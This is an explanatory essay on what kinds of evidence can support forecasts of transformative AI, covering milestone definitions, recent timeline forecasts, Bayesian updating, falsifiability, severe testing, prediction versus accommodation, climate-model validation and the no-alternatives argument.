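# What kinds of evidence can support forecasts of transformative AI

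## Transformative AI and why forecasts of it cannot be checked in advance

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governments, companies and researchers want to know when it might arrive because the answer affects how soon they have to prepare. Nobody can test a forecast of its arrival before the forecast date, so forecasters rely on measured trends in AI, comparisons with earlier technologies, theory, formal models and expert opinion. How credible a forecast is depends on the quality of that evidence and on which milestone it predicts, since several different milestones have similar names.

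### The milestones

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He gave two definitions. The rough one is the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The detailed one has three conditions, any of which is enough:

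- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

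Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though he noted that neither strictly implies the other. The rough definition concerns an effect on the world, while the first two conditions of the detailed one concern what AI systems can do. Machines able to do most paid work might have little effect for years if laws forbade their use or firms were slow to reorganise. People with access to a new system could also start testing its abilities at once, but they could not compare its effect with that of the industrial revolution until the transition was well under way.

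Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding idea. Karnofsky took his definition from Wikipedia at the time: a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human being can. He described high-level machine intelligence, when discussing a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The term's meaning has varied, however. Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* cites a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, who asked when unaided machines would do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a good deal harder than matching a typical human in most professions.

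Karnofsky expected that AGI or high-level machine intelligence would probably count as transformative, but that AI could become transformative without being either. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to qualify, even if it were useless at most other jobs. On his view, then, a forecast for AGI tends to give too late a date for transformative AI, by an unknown margin.

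Much of the current argument is about narrower milestones inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the automated coder milestone as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.

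Both definitions compare AI alone with people alone, within one kind of firm. The automated coder writes software but need not be good at choosing which experiments are worth running. The superhuman AI researcher must be good at both, but neither definition requires any ability in medicine, law or management, or any effect on the wider economy. The two milestones matter for forecasts of transformative AI because of a further claim, known as the intelligence explosion, which needs its own evidence. It holds that automated researchers would build better AI, which would do better research, and that progress would accelerate rapidly. The milestones are also hard to verify, because a company will probably never face the choice that either definition describes. Informed people could therefore disagree about whether a milestone had been reached, even if they could examine the system.

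### What a forecast is

A forecast gives a probability, or a spread of probabilities over dates, for a stated event under stated conditions. In the later essay, for example, Karnofsky forecasts a more than 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers all later dates and the possibility that it never arrives.

A single year summarizes such a spread, and different summaries can be years apart. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the other 43% over later years and "never". The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, but the year by which arrival becomes more likely than not (the median) is 2030. There was a similar gap in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of superhuman AI by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In November 2025 they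 added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

A forecast's conditions matter as much as its dates. For their current forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. If governments or companies agreed to a long pause and no superhuman AI researcher appeared, the absence would not count against the forecast.

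Forecasts stated as probabilities are also harder to check. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain on several hundred days can count how often it rained. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, and a single outcome is weak evidence about whether 50% was a better estimate than 30%. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and called very high uncertainty the only defensible position. That forecast is still open. If 2036 passes without transformative AI, the outcome will be consistent with a 10% forecast, which implies a 90% chance that transformative AI does not arrive by then.

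So a forecast has to be judged by its support, which comes in several kinds. Data are measurements of the world, such as the length of tasks that AI systems can complete or how much companies spend on computing. Historical analogy compares AI with earlier cases, such as past technologies or past attempts at a distant research goal. Theory gives a reason why one thing should lead to another, such as why automating research should speed up economic growth. Internal consistency means that a model's assumptions and results agree with one another, though they may still not match the world. Expert judgement is the opinion of people who know the subject, and it may draw on all four other kinds.

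The choice of method can change a forecast considerably. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* lists the approaches behind his own estimates. The 2017 survey of AI researchers implied a probability of about 70% by 2100. The biological anchors method estimates what it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford to do so. It gave about 80%. Another method ignored nearly everything specific about AI and used only how long people had been trying, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. It gave 20%, which Karnofsky treated as a guide to how heavy the burden of proof should be. Someone who accepted all the same measurements but regarded 20% as the best estimate available would end up far below his own estimate of two thirds.

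### How this differs from forecasting weather or elections

People trust some forecasts, but Karnofsky gives three reasons why transformative AI is a harder case than tomorrow's weather or the next election.

One is the long horizon. Weather forecasts cover days and election forecasts cover months, but he was forecasting over decades. This makes the task harder and leaves outsiders without a relevant track record for judging the forecaster.

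Forecasts of transformative AI also lack similar past cases. The website FiveThirtyEight based its election forecasts on hundreds of polls and a model of how well polls had predicted earlier elections, so its forecasters had some idea of how large their errors usually were. Forecasters of transformative AI have no earlier transitions from which to learn this. Karnofsky concedes that they must rely more on intuition and guesswork, even in deciding which data are relevant.

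Transformative AI is also an unfamiliar outcome. A demographer can forecast when the world's population will reach ten billion by extending the population trend, but there is no agreed measure of how transformative AI is that rises year by year towards a known threshold. Karnofsky instead looks for underlying quantities that do change regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models, and argues that transformative AI becomes likely once they reach a certain level. He compares this to heating water. There are no bubbles at 150° Fahrenheit, but anyone who knows that water boils at 212° can predict them.

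We know the boiling point of water because people have boiled it many times, but no one has watched an AI system become transformative. A trend can show how fast AI capabilities are improving, but some other argument has to establish what level of capability would be transformative. Much nearer milestones have the same problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had been forecasting the automated coder from the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they acknowledge that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

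Karnofsky was writing about decades, but some of today's forecasts concern the next one to three years, so the long horizon is a weaker objection to them. If someone says in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, the forecast can be checked fairly directly within fourteen months, subject to the arguments about definition already mentioned. The lack of similar cases is only a slightly smaller problem than it was. Forecasters can now compare some of their earlier short-range predictions about AI with what happened, but there is still no past case of machines taking over AI research. The outcome also remains almost as unfamiliar as before.

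A short forecast horizon also doesn't help people who need to act before the event. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development before a superhuman AI researcher exists. If their predicted date is right, waiting to confirm it would use up the time in which a pause could do any good.

### How far current forecasts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel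 would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave this a probability of 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at forecasting, gave a median of 2047.

The year 2050 is therefore conditional and easy to misquote. Multiplying the 80% by the later figures gives overall probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are approximate, since medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but they suggest that the panel's overall probability of AGI passes 50% some time after 2050.

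On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues published a very different forecast. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Lifland as saying his own median estimate had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The two forecasts are for dates 23 years apart, but they cannot be compared directly because they predict different events. The first is that AI will take over research within an AI company. The second is that a majority of a panel will agree that there is an affordable commercial product that beats strong professionals in every desk-based occupation. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second much later. The conditions also differ, because the Institute's experts could allow for regulation, war or a deliberate pause.

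Different targets explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast what they call top-expert-dominating AI, which would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. This is much closer to the Institute's AGI, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Institute's experts gave their version only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. Some of the difference may reflect timing. The largest influence on the November forecast was a new estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The panel answered in the spring, so it could not have taken that estimate into account. But Lifland's earlier median for the narrower milestone, about 2030, was already much earlier than the panel's forecast.

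People who have seen the newer evidence also disagree with each other. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

To decide which forecast to believe, readers need to examine what supports each part of it and how strong that support is, because comparing the dates will not settle the question. The November forecast depends heavily on one estimate of the pace of work at one company, projected forward using several extrapolations and a model. The 2050 figure depends on the judgement of a panel whose members may have had different reasons for giving similar answers.

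## What counts as evidence for a claim that cannot yet be tested

Although no one can check today whether transformative AI will arrive by 2036, people can already observe things that are more likely if it will than if it won't. Philosophers of science disagree about how best to describe this kind of support, but most accept that an observation supports a claim only if it would have been less likely if the claim were false.

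### The odds formula

The Bayesian account turns that requirement into arithmetic. It treats a person's confidence in a claim as a probability and gives a rule for changing it when new evidence arrives. The rule is simplest when stated in odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe a person's confidence in the claim before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds describe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

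Suppose someone gives a 30% chance, or prior odds of 3 to 7, to the claim that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. She then learns of a result that had a 90% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Multiplying her prior odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, gives new odds of 4.5 to 7, or about 39%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds like ours, the claim is true in 300, and the result appears in 270 of those. It also appears in 420 of the 700 worlds where the claim is false. The claim is therefore true in 270 of the 690 worlds with the result, or about 39%.

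An impressive result can therefore be weak evidence. For example, an AI system might beat human experts in a hard examination after people who expect transformative AI by 2036 had given this a 95% chance and people who expect it much later had given it a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, which would raise a 30% probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 31%. A result that both groups thought unlikely could be much more informative. If the first group had given it a 10% chance and the second a 2% chance, the ratio would be 5, and the probability would rise from 30% to 68%.

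The absence of an expected result is also evidence. In the first example, the result had a 10% chance of not appearing if the claim was true and a 40% chance if it was false, so its absence would have lowered the claim's probability from 30% to about 10%. Someone who raises a forecast a little after each expected success should be prepared to lower it a lot when one doesn't occur.

"False" can also cover very different possibilities. If transformative AI does not arrive by 2036, it might arrive in 2040 or never. Suppose the same person gives 30% to arrival by 2036, 30% to arrival between 2037 and 2060, and 40% to anything later, including never. The result has a probability of 0.9 in the first case, 0.85 in the second and 0.41 in the third. The last two probabilities have a weighted average of about 0.6, so the overall likelihood ratio is still 1.5. The chance of arrival by 2036 still rises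 to 39%, but the chance of arrival between 2037 and 2060 also rises, to 37%. The result is decent evidence for arrival by 2060, but it barely helps distinguish arrival by 2036 from arrival in 2040. Much of the evidence that people offer for a specific early date could have the same limitation.

Bayes' rule requires estimates of how likely an observation would be if the forecast were right and if it were wrong. For a coin or a medical test, people can estimate likelihoods from repeated trials. For transformative AI, someone has to judge how probable the observation would be if the forecast were wrong, and two careful people may judge this differently. Using the rule at least lets them see where they disagree. They can also multiply the likelihood ratios for several observations, but only if the observations are independent, and evidence about AI often isn't.

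Forecasters also already know much of the relevant evidence when they make a forecast. If a forecaster is already certain of an observation, its probability is 1 whatever else is true, and the formula gives it no weight. The philosopher Colin Howson's solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), is to work out what prior one would have had without the observation and update from that. A forecaster whose 30% already reflects last year's test scores cannot use those scores again to reach 39%.

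### Falsifiability and severe tests

Karl Popper wanted to know what separates science from theories such as Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's account of history, whose supporters, he thought, could adjust them to explain anything that happened. He answered that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some observations and would be refuted if someone made one of them. He held that confirmations count only when they come from risky predictions, which people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. Even then, he denied that passing a test made a theory probable. He thought scientists should accept it tentatively until it failed one.

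By Popper's standard of falsifiability, a claim can be scientific before anyone can test it. "Transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2036" is falsifiable because the date could pass without it. Replacing the date with "soon" would make the claim unfalsifiable unless the speaker defined "soon". Karnofsky's probabilistic forecast for 2036 fits this standard poorly because neither outcome would contradict it.

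The assumptions behind a forecast can often be tested long before the forecast itself. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the length of task AI systems can complete will double every six months. That length should then quadruple in a year, which anyone can check. If it grows by only half, the assumption is wrong and the forecast has less support.

After a failed prediction, the forecaster could abandon the forecast or change a smaller assumption to save it. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, thought that scientists normally keep a core theory and adjust the assumptions around it. He considered this acceptable if the adjustments led to new predictions and some of these came true. An adjustment that only removes the conflict with the evidence is called *ad hoc*. For example, when chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory that burning releases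 a substance called phlogiston proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This saved the theory but contradicted what everyone believed about weight.

A forecaster who misses a date and blames slow adoption by businesses is doing the same thing, unless she can point to something else that should be true if she is right, such as capable systems sitting unused. Sceptics can do it too, by saying after every AI success that the test must have been too easy. They should be able to name in advance a test that would be hard enough.

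In Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, a claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. One of her examples is a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance, so an investigator who picked them out afterwards would not have tested them severely. Someone who looks through 50 measures of AI progress and presents the few that are speeding up has the same problem. If each measure has a one in twenty chance of seeming to speed up through random variation, two or three will do so on average even when nothing has changed.

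A long-range forecast cannot yet have passed a severe test, but some of its assumptions may have. Suppose independent testers give an AI system programming jobs that usually take a skilled person eight hours, and make sure it could not have seen the solutions. If it completes most of them, the claim that it can do such jobs has passed a severe test. The result does not severely test the claim that similar systems will soon automate AI research, because the system could easily have done well even if that claim were false.

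Mayo's approach does not need a prior, which helps when people disagree about what the prior should be. But it doesn't produce a probability for the forecast, and someone deciding how urgently to prepare needs one. Severity is a good standard for judging individual findings, and the odds formula shows how much a finding should change the forecast.

### Predicting a result and fitting a model to it

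Suppose two models match the last five years of AI progress equally well, but one was published five years ago and the other was built last week. Most people would trust the older model more. Philosophers call the older model's success prediction and the newer model's accommodation, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether the difference matters. William Whewell believed that a theory that predicted a surprising result could not have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill thought it strange that scientists should be impressed by such predictions.

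Patrick Maher's thought experiment shows why Whewell's view is attractive. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the sequence and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. The chance of doing this by luck is one in 2⁹⁹, so she almost certainly has a reliable method, and it makes sense to trust her prediction for the last toss. The first person's list is just as accurate, but it isn't evidence that he can predict coin tosses.

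*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) describes overfitting, a problem that applies directly to forecasting models. Data contain random errors as well as a real pattern. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit both, and it then predicts badly because the errors will not repeat. For example, a straight line, which has two adjustable parameters, will miss most of ten measurements slightly, while a curve with ten parameters can pass through every point and still be far off on the eleventh.

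Their argument builds on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate a model's predictive accuracy from its fit and its simplicity:

score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose a model with two parameters has a log probability of −20, and one with six parameters fits better, at −18. Subtracting the number of parameters from each gives scores of −22 and −24, so the simpler model should predict better despite its worse fit.

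To work out when prediction matters, Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny sees some of the data, proposes a theory and correctly predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. If they propose the same theory, or if other people can calculate and compare the scores of both theories, Penny's prediction makes no difference. Her success matters when other people do not know which theories the two proposed or how they built them, because it is then evidence that she did not overfit. Readers of AI forecasts are often in this position, since they may see a model's final settings without knowing how many others its author tried.

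Fitting a claim to data can even amount to a severe test. In Mayo's example, someone averages the exam scores of everyone in a class and then states the average. He built the claim from the data, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. The philosopher Marc Lange makes a related point with a version of the coin example in which the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The pattern is then obvious, and people trust a prediction of the next toss almost as much when it comes from someone who watched the tosses as when it comes from someone who predicted all 99.

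Fitted trends usually fall somewhere in between, and John Worrall's distinction between a theory's core and the adjustable values that scientists fill in from data helps explain why. Physicists who believed that light is a wave could calculate the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light from the bright and dark bands it produced. The bands supported that wavelength only if light was a wave, and physicists needed other evidence for that. Similarly, fitting a doubling time to measurements of AI gives the rate of progress if progress is exponential. Two measurements are enough to calculate the doubling time, but they can't test whether progress is exponential. If another eighteen measurements lie close to the same curve, they support the exponential pattern, but only for the years they cover.

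In favour of accommodation, Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated if the theory came after them. This matters whenever a company both predicts and measures its own progress. However, Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, cite the philosopher Michael Gardner's view that lying about having made a prediction is akin to fabricating experimental results. Publishing a dated prediction makes this lie much harder to tell.

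### The example of climate projections

Climate scientists have faced a similar problem for decades. No one can yet compare a projection for 2100 with the climate of 2100, but governments have to decide now what to do about emissions. They rely on numerical models, computer programs that use equations and measurements to calculate how a system will change.

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that no one can verify a numerical earth science model, if "verify" means showing that it is true. They took most of their examples from groundwater and nuclear waste storage, but they said the principles were general and mentioned climate models as a case where policy was at stake. They thought the same was no doubt true of many economic models.

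The paper's argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is a closed system because its symbols have fixed meanings and nothing outside can interfere, whereas the earth is an open system. In the paper's example, someone promises to stay at home and work if it rains, but when it rains she goes out because her mother has died. Her promise was sincere but left out something that no one had foreseen. The reverse inference also fails, since finding her at home working does not show that it is raining. A scientist who concludes that a model is true because its predictions came true is making the same mistake.

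Models of natural systems are open partly because modellers never have all the inputs. They may know how easily water passes through rock at a few drill holes and have to estimate it everywhere else, often at a much larger scale than they measured. The data also rest on assumptions. Even the average temperature of the earth depends on many decisions about how to combine measurements.

More than one model can match the same observations, and two errors inside a model can cancel out. Suppose a climate model exaggerates both the warming caused by carbon dioxide and the cooling caused by particle pollution. It could match twentieth-century temperatures very well. If countries then cleaned up their air while carbon dioxide continued to rise, the errors would no longer cancel out, and the model would predict too much warming.

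Some modellers try to guard against this by dividing their data in two. They adjust the model to match one part, which earth scientists call calibration, and then check it against the other. Oreskes and colleagues objected that modellers almost always had to make further adjustments at the second stage, which turned the check into more calibration. They also cited a review of five cases in which researchers compared a model's predictions with later events. None of the five models had predicted accurately. In several cases the modellers had used records too short to include the full range of conditions, and the same concern applies to forecasts that extend a few years of AI data.

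They thought observations could confirm a model to some degree, especially if the observations were numerous and varied. They also considered models useful for exploring "what if" questions and finding out which missing data matter most, but were most suspicious of models that people use to support a conclusion they have already reached. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found some authors calling validation essential, others calling it impossible, and others saying that a model can only be invalidated.

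The philosopher Wendy Parker has proposed a way to resolve this dispute. She argues that scientists should assess whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether the whole model is true, because every climate model simplifies and is false in some respects. A model might be good enough to estimate the rise in average global temperature over fifty years, but not to predict rainfall in one valley. To test a model, scientists would work out which of its features matter for the purpose and look for evidence about those features.

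Adequacy for purpose is a more useful standard, but it can be abused. Oreskes and her co-authors had already criticised a version of it in the planning of a nuclear waste site, where modellers wanted a model adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. That left open whether the regulations were adequate. People can also relax the standard until the model meets it. For AI forecasts, a model has to be adequate for the purpose readers will use it for. A curve may be adequate for estimating the length of tasks AI systems will be able to complete next year but inadequate for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, which depends on many things the curve leaves out.

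Climate projections also have support that AI forecasts lack, most importantly from established physics. Scientists know from laboratory measurements that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and climate models must conserve energy. This knowledge does not depend on how well any model matches past temperatures, so it provides the kind of independent support for the core theory that Worrall asked for. AI forecasters have no comparable law for predicting how much research an AI system will be able to do after a given increase in computing power, or how much economic change would follow.

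Climate scientists also have long records. Thermometer readings cover well over a century, and ice cores preserve evidence of the atmosphere from hundreds of thousands of years, including periods very different from today. Scientists can also compare some early projections of warming with what happened. The measurements used in AI forecasts cover a much shorter period, and researchers keep replacing the tests as they become too easy for new systems.

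Philosophers disagree about how to count the evidence for climate models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl see no special value in prediction when scientists assess these models, while Mathias Frisch thinks successful prediction has some. Agreement among several models is also hard to weigh, because they may share the same mistakes.

AI forecasters could borrow a method from climate scientists, who calculate how much warming would follow from different levels of emissions rather than predicting what governments will do about emissions. This separates uncertainty about the climate from uncertainty about politics. An AI forecast does something similar when it gives one date for continued investment and another for a deliberate slowdown.

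### Can a lack of alternatives support a theory?

String theory is an extreme case of a claim that cannot yet be tested. It attempts a unified account of matter and forces, but its distinctive effects are far beyond the reach of existing experiments. Some physicists trust it anyway, partly because no one has found another theory that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* that the lack of alternatives can be a legitimate reason for confidence.

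Their argument has two steps. If scientists have searched hard for an alternative to a theory and found none, this suggests that few alternatives exist. If few exist, the theory scientists did find is more likely to be right. "Right" here means consistent with all past and future observations, which is weaker than true. An alternative has to satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments. A theory that differs only in the value of a parameter does not count as an alternative.

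They prove that the failed search raises the probability of the theory if the following conditions hold:

- Once someone knows how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists found none tells them nothing more about whether the theory is right.
- The difficulty of the problem, which includes the limits of the scientists' skill and equipment, is independent of the number of alternatives.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
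- A larger number of alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be right.
- The number of alternatives makes a real difference, at least somewhere, both to the search and to the theory's chances.

The last condition also rules out certainty that the number of alternatives is infinite.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a theory is equally likely to have few alternatives or many. It has a 60% chance of being right if there are few and a 20% chance if there are many, so its overall chance is 40%. If scientists would fail to find an alternative 90% of the time when there are few and 50% of the time when there are many, their failure raises the theory's chance to about 46%. Now suppose the problem is so hard that they would fail 95% of the time with few alternatives and 90% of the time with many. Their failure then raises the theory's chance only to 40.5%.

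Dawid and colleagues recognise that a failed search for alternatives may be better evidence that the problem is too hard than that the theory is right. Menon (2018) argues in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that their proof guarantees some support for the theory but cannot guarantee more than a negligible amount. Dawid replied that the priors needed for significant support are plausible in a successful field of research. This fits the original paper's suggestion that scientists look at the record of similar theories. If many of those passed later tests, that is a reason to think there were few alternatives to them, and perhaps to the new theory too. The argument then depends on a record of empirical success elsewhere in the field.

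Other critics question the conditions themselves. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singles out the assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's complexity, and proves a more general version of the theorem. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the fourth condition assumes what the argument needs to prove. Someone who thinks that only observations within a theory's own subject can support it has no reason to accept that its probability depends on how many alternatives it has.

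Van Basshuysen adds a less convincing counterexample. It has ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply some further background claim. Ruling out one of those five lowers the probability of the background claim from 50% to about 44%, and he takes this as a reason to lower the probabilities of the other four. But that counts the same information twice, because the nine remaining hypotheses have a probability of about 11% each, and the four that imply the background claim already add up to 44%. He is more convincing when he says that it matters which alternatives exist as well as how many.

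The best-known success for this kind of reasoning is the Higgs particle. In an article on Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger point out that physicists had been fairly sure the particle existed since the mid-1980s, long before it was discovered at CERN, because nothing else seemed to make particle physics consistent. Woit, in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism*, finds the comparison with string theory hard to take seriously, because the Higgs particle belonged to a theory that physicists had already tested exhaustively. Physicists also did know of alternatives, but these were more complicated and had no evidence to support them.

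Forecasters of AI sometimes argue similarly that progress will probably continue because no one has identified a convincing obstacle to it. This argument may carry some weight if people who understand the technology have searched hard for obstacles and would have been likely to find them. It is very weak as an argument for a particular date, because there are many alternatives. The methods that Karnofsky compared gave very different probabilities, all compatible with what anyone had observed at the time.

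### Four questions about any piece of support

These ideas lead to four practical questions, which apply equally to evidence for an early date and evidence for a late one.

1. Would we expect to see something different if the forecast were false? This is the likelihood ratio in everyday language. It helps to name a specific alternative, such as arrival ten years later, and ask how surprising the evidence would be in that case. If it would not be surprising, the evidence should hardly change the forecast, however remarkable it is in itself.

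2. Did someone predict the result, or fit the forecast to it afterwards? A dated prediction is the best sign that nobody adjusted the model to match. If the forecaster did use the result, the next thing to check is how many adjustable parameters the model has and how many versions its author tried. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, for example, is part of the basis for the November forecast by Lifland and his colleagues, so it cannot also count as a prediction that came true.

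3. Does the evidence concern the event itself or a proxy for it? A proxy is something easier to measure that people use in its place, such as an examination score in place of the ability to do a job. Evidence about a proxy needs a second argument to connect it to the event, and that argument may be the weaker of the two.

4. Could other people check it? Outsiders can repeat a calculation if they have the data and the method, and they can look for the errors that its author missed. When a company reports a result about its own systems and keeps the details private, readers also have to estimate how likely it would be to publish that result if the truth were less impressive.

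## Breaking a forecast into claims and sorting what supports each

Those four questions deal with one piece of support at a time, but a forecast with a date usually depends on several claims, each with its own kind of support. A forecaster might have good measurements for one claim and little more than a guess for another. If the date depends mostly on the guess, the measurements don't make the forecast much more reliable. Readers need to separate the claims before they can judge the forecast.

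### The procedure

1. Fix the event and how people would recognise it. Two people who disagree about the forecast should be able to agree afterwards about who was right. "AI will transform the economy" fails this test, but "world output will grow by more than 15% in a single year" passes it.

2. Fix the conditions, such as "no deliberate slowdown", and say what would break them.

3. List the claims that must be true for the event to happen by the date. To find missing claims, imagine that everything on the list is true and the event still hasn't happened. Someone who predicts that AI will do most office work by 2032 may have listed only claims about what AI will be able to do. Firms might have such systems and not use them, so the list also needs a claim about adoption.

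4. Label each claim's support as data, analogy, theory, model structure or judgement. "Model structure" means that a claim follows from the way someone built a model, so that its only support is the model's internal consistency. If a claim needs two labels, split it. The past fall in the price of computing is data, but a further fall until 2040 isn't, because no one has measured it.

5. Mark the claims that move the date most. Change each one within the range that informed people find reasonable, and see how far the date moves. The claims that move it a long way and have weak support deserve the most attention.

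### Forecasts with conditions

A conditional forecast can be sound and still differ a lot from the overall probability of the event. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 60% chance by 2035 without a deliberate slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Quoting her forecast as 60% leaves out the chance she gives to a slowdown.

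The phrase "if nobody slows AI down" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the futures in which no slowdown happens, or to what would happen if governments and companies were unable to slow AI down. If governments would act only after alarming progress, the futures without a slowdown will include many in which progress was disappointing. Transformative AI would then tend to arrive later in the futures without a slowdown than it would if nobody could intervene. A forecaster should say which meaning she intends, because someone deciding whether a slowdown is necessary needs a forecast of the second kind.

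In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasters ask how their dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They point out that an official who is told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers then checked and revised the text.

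### An earlier classification

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, classified whole predictions rather than the claims inside them. They counted any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and distinguished four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for milestones, such as an AI passing the Turing test by 2000.
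- Scenarios say what will follow if certain conditions hold, for instance that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.
- Plans say that a particular course of action would succeed, such as building AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it.
- Issues and metastatements concern problems with approaches to AI, or the field as a whole. The claim that AI is impossible belongs here.

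They also listed six methods by which people arrive at predictions. These correspond only roughly to the labels used here.

| Method | How it works | Nearest label here |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Calculates the outcome from known causes, as in physics | Theory, with model structure |
| Non-causal model | Extends a trend without knowing what drives it | Data for the past trend only |
| Outside view | Treats the new case as one of a group of similar cases | Analogy |
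| Philosophical argument | Argues that AI is impossible, or that it requires the solution of some problem | Theory |
| Expert judgement | Relies on an expert to fill gaps in the argument | Judgement |
| Non-expert judgement | Relies on someone outside their own field | Judgement |

Their scheme differs mainly in having no separate category for data. It places both a measured trend and the assumption that the trend will continue in the non-causal model, whereas the procedure above separates them. But it does distinguish experts from non-experts, whom the procedure groups under the single label "judgement".

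Under either scheme, Armstrong and his co-authors recommend extracting a testable statement from an argument even if its author did not offer one. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself, known as its Gödel sentence. The argument places no limit on what a machine could do, so no performance by a machine could refute it. Armstrong and his co-authors extract a weaker but testable prediction, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. They warn against using this method to water down an argument one dislikes.

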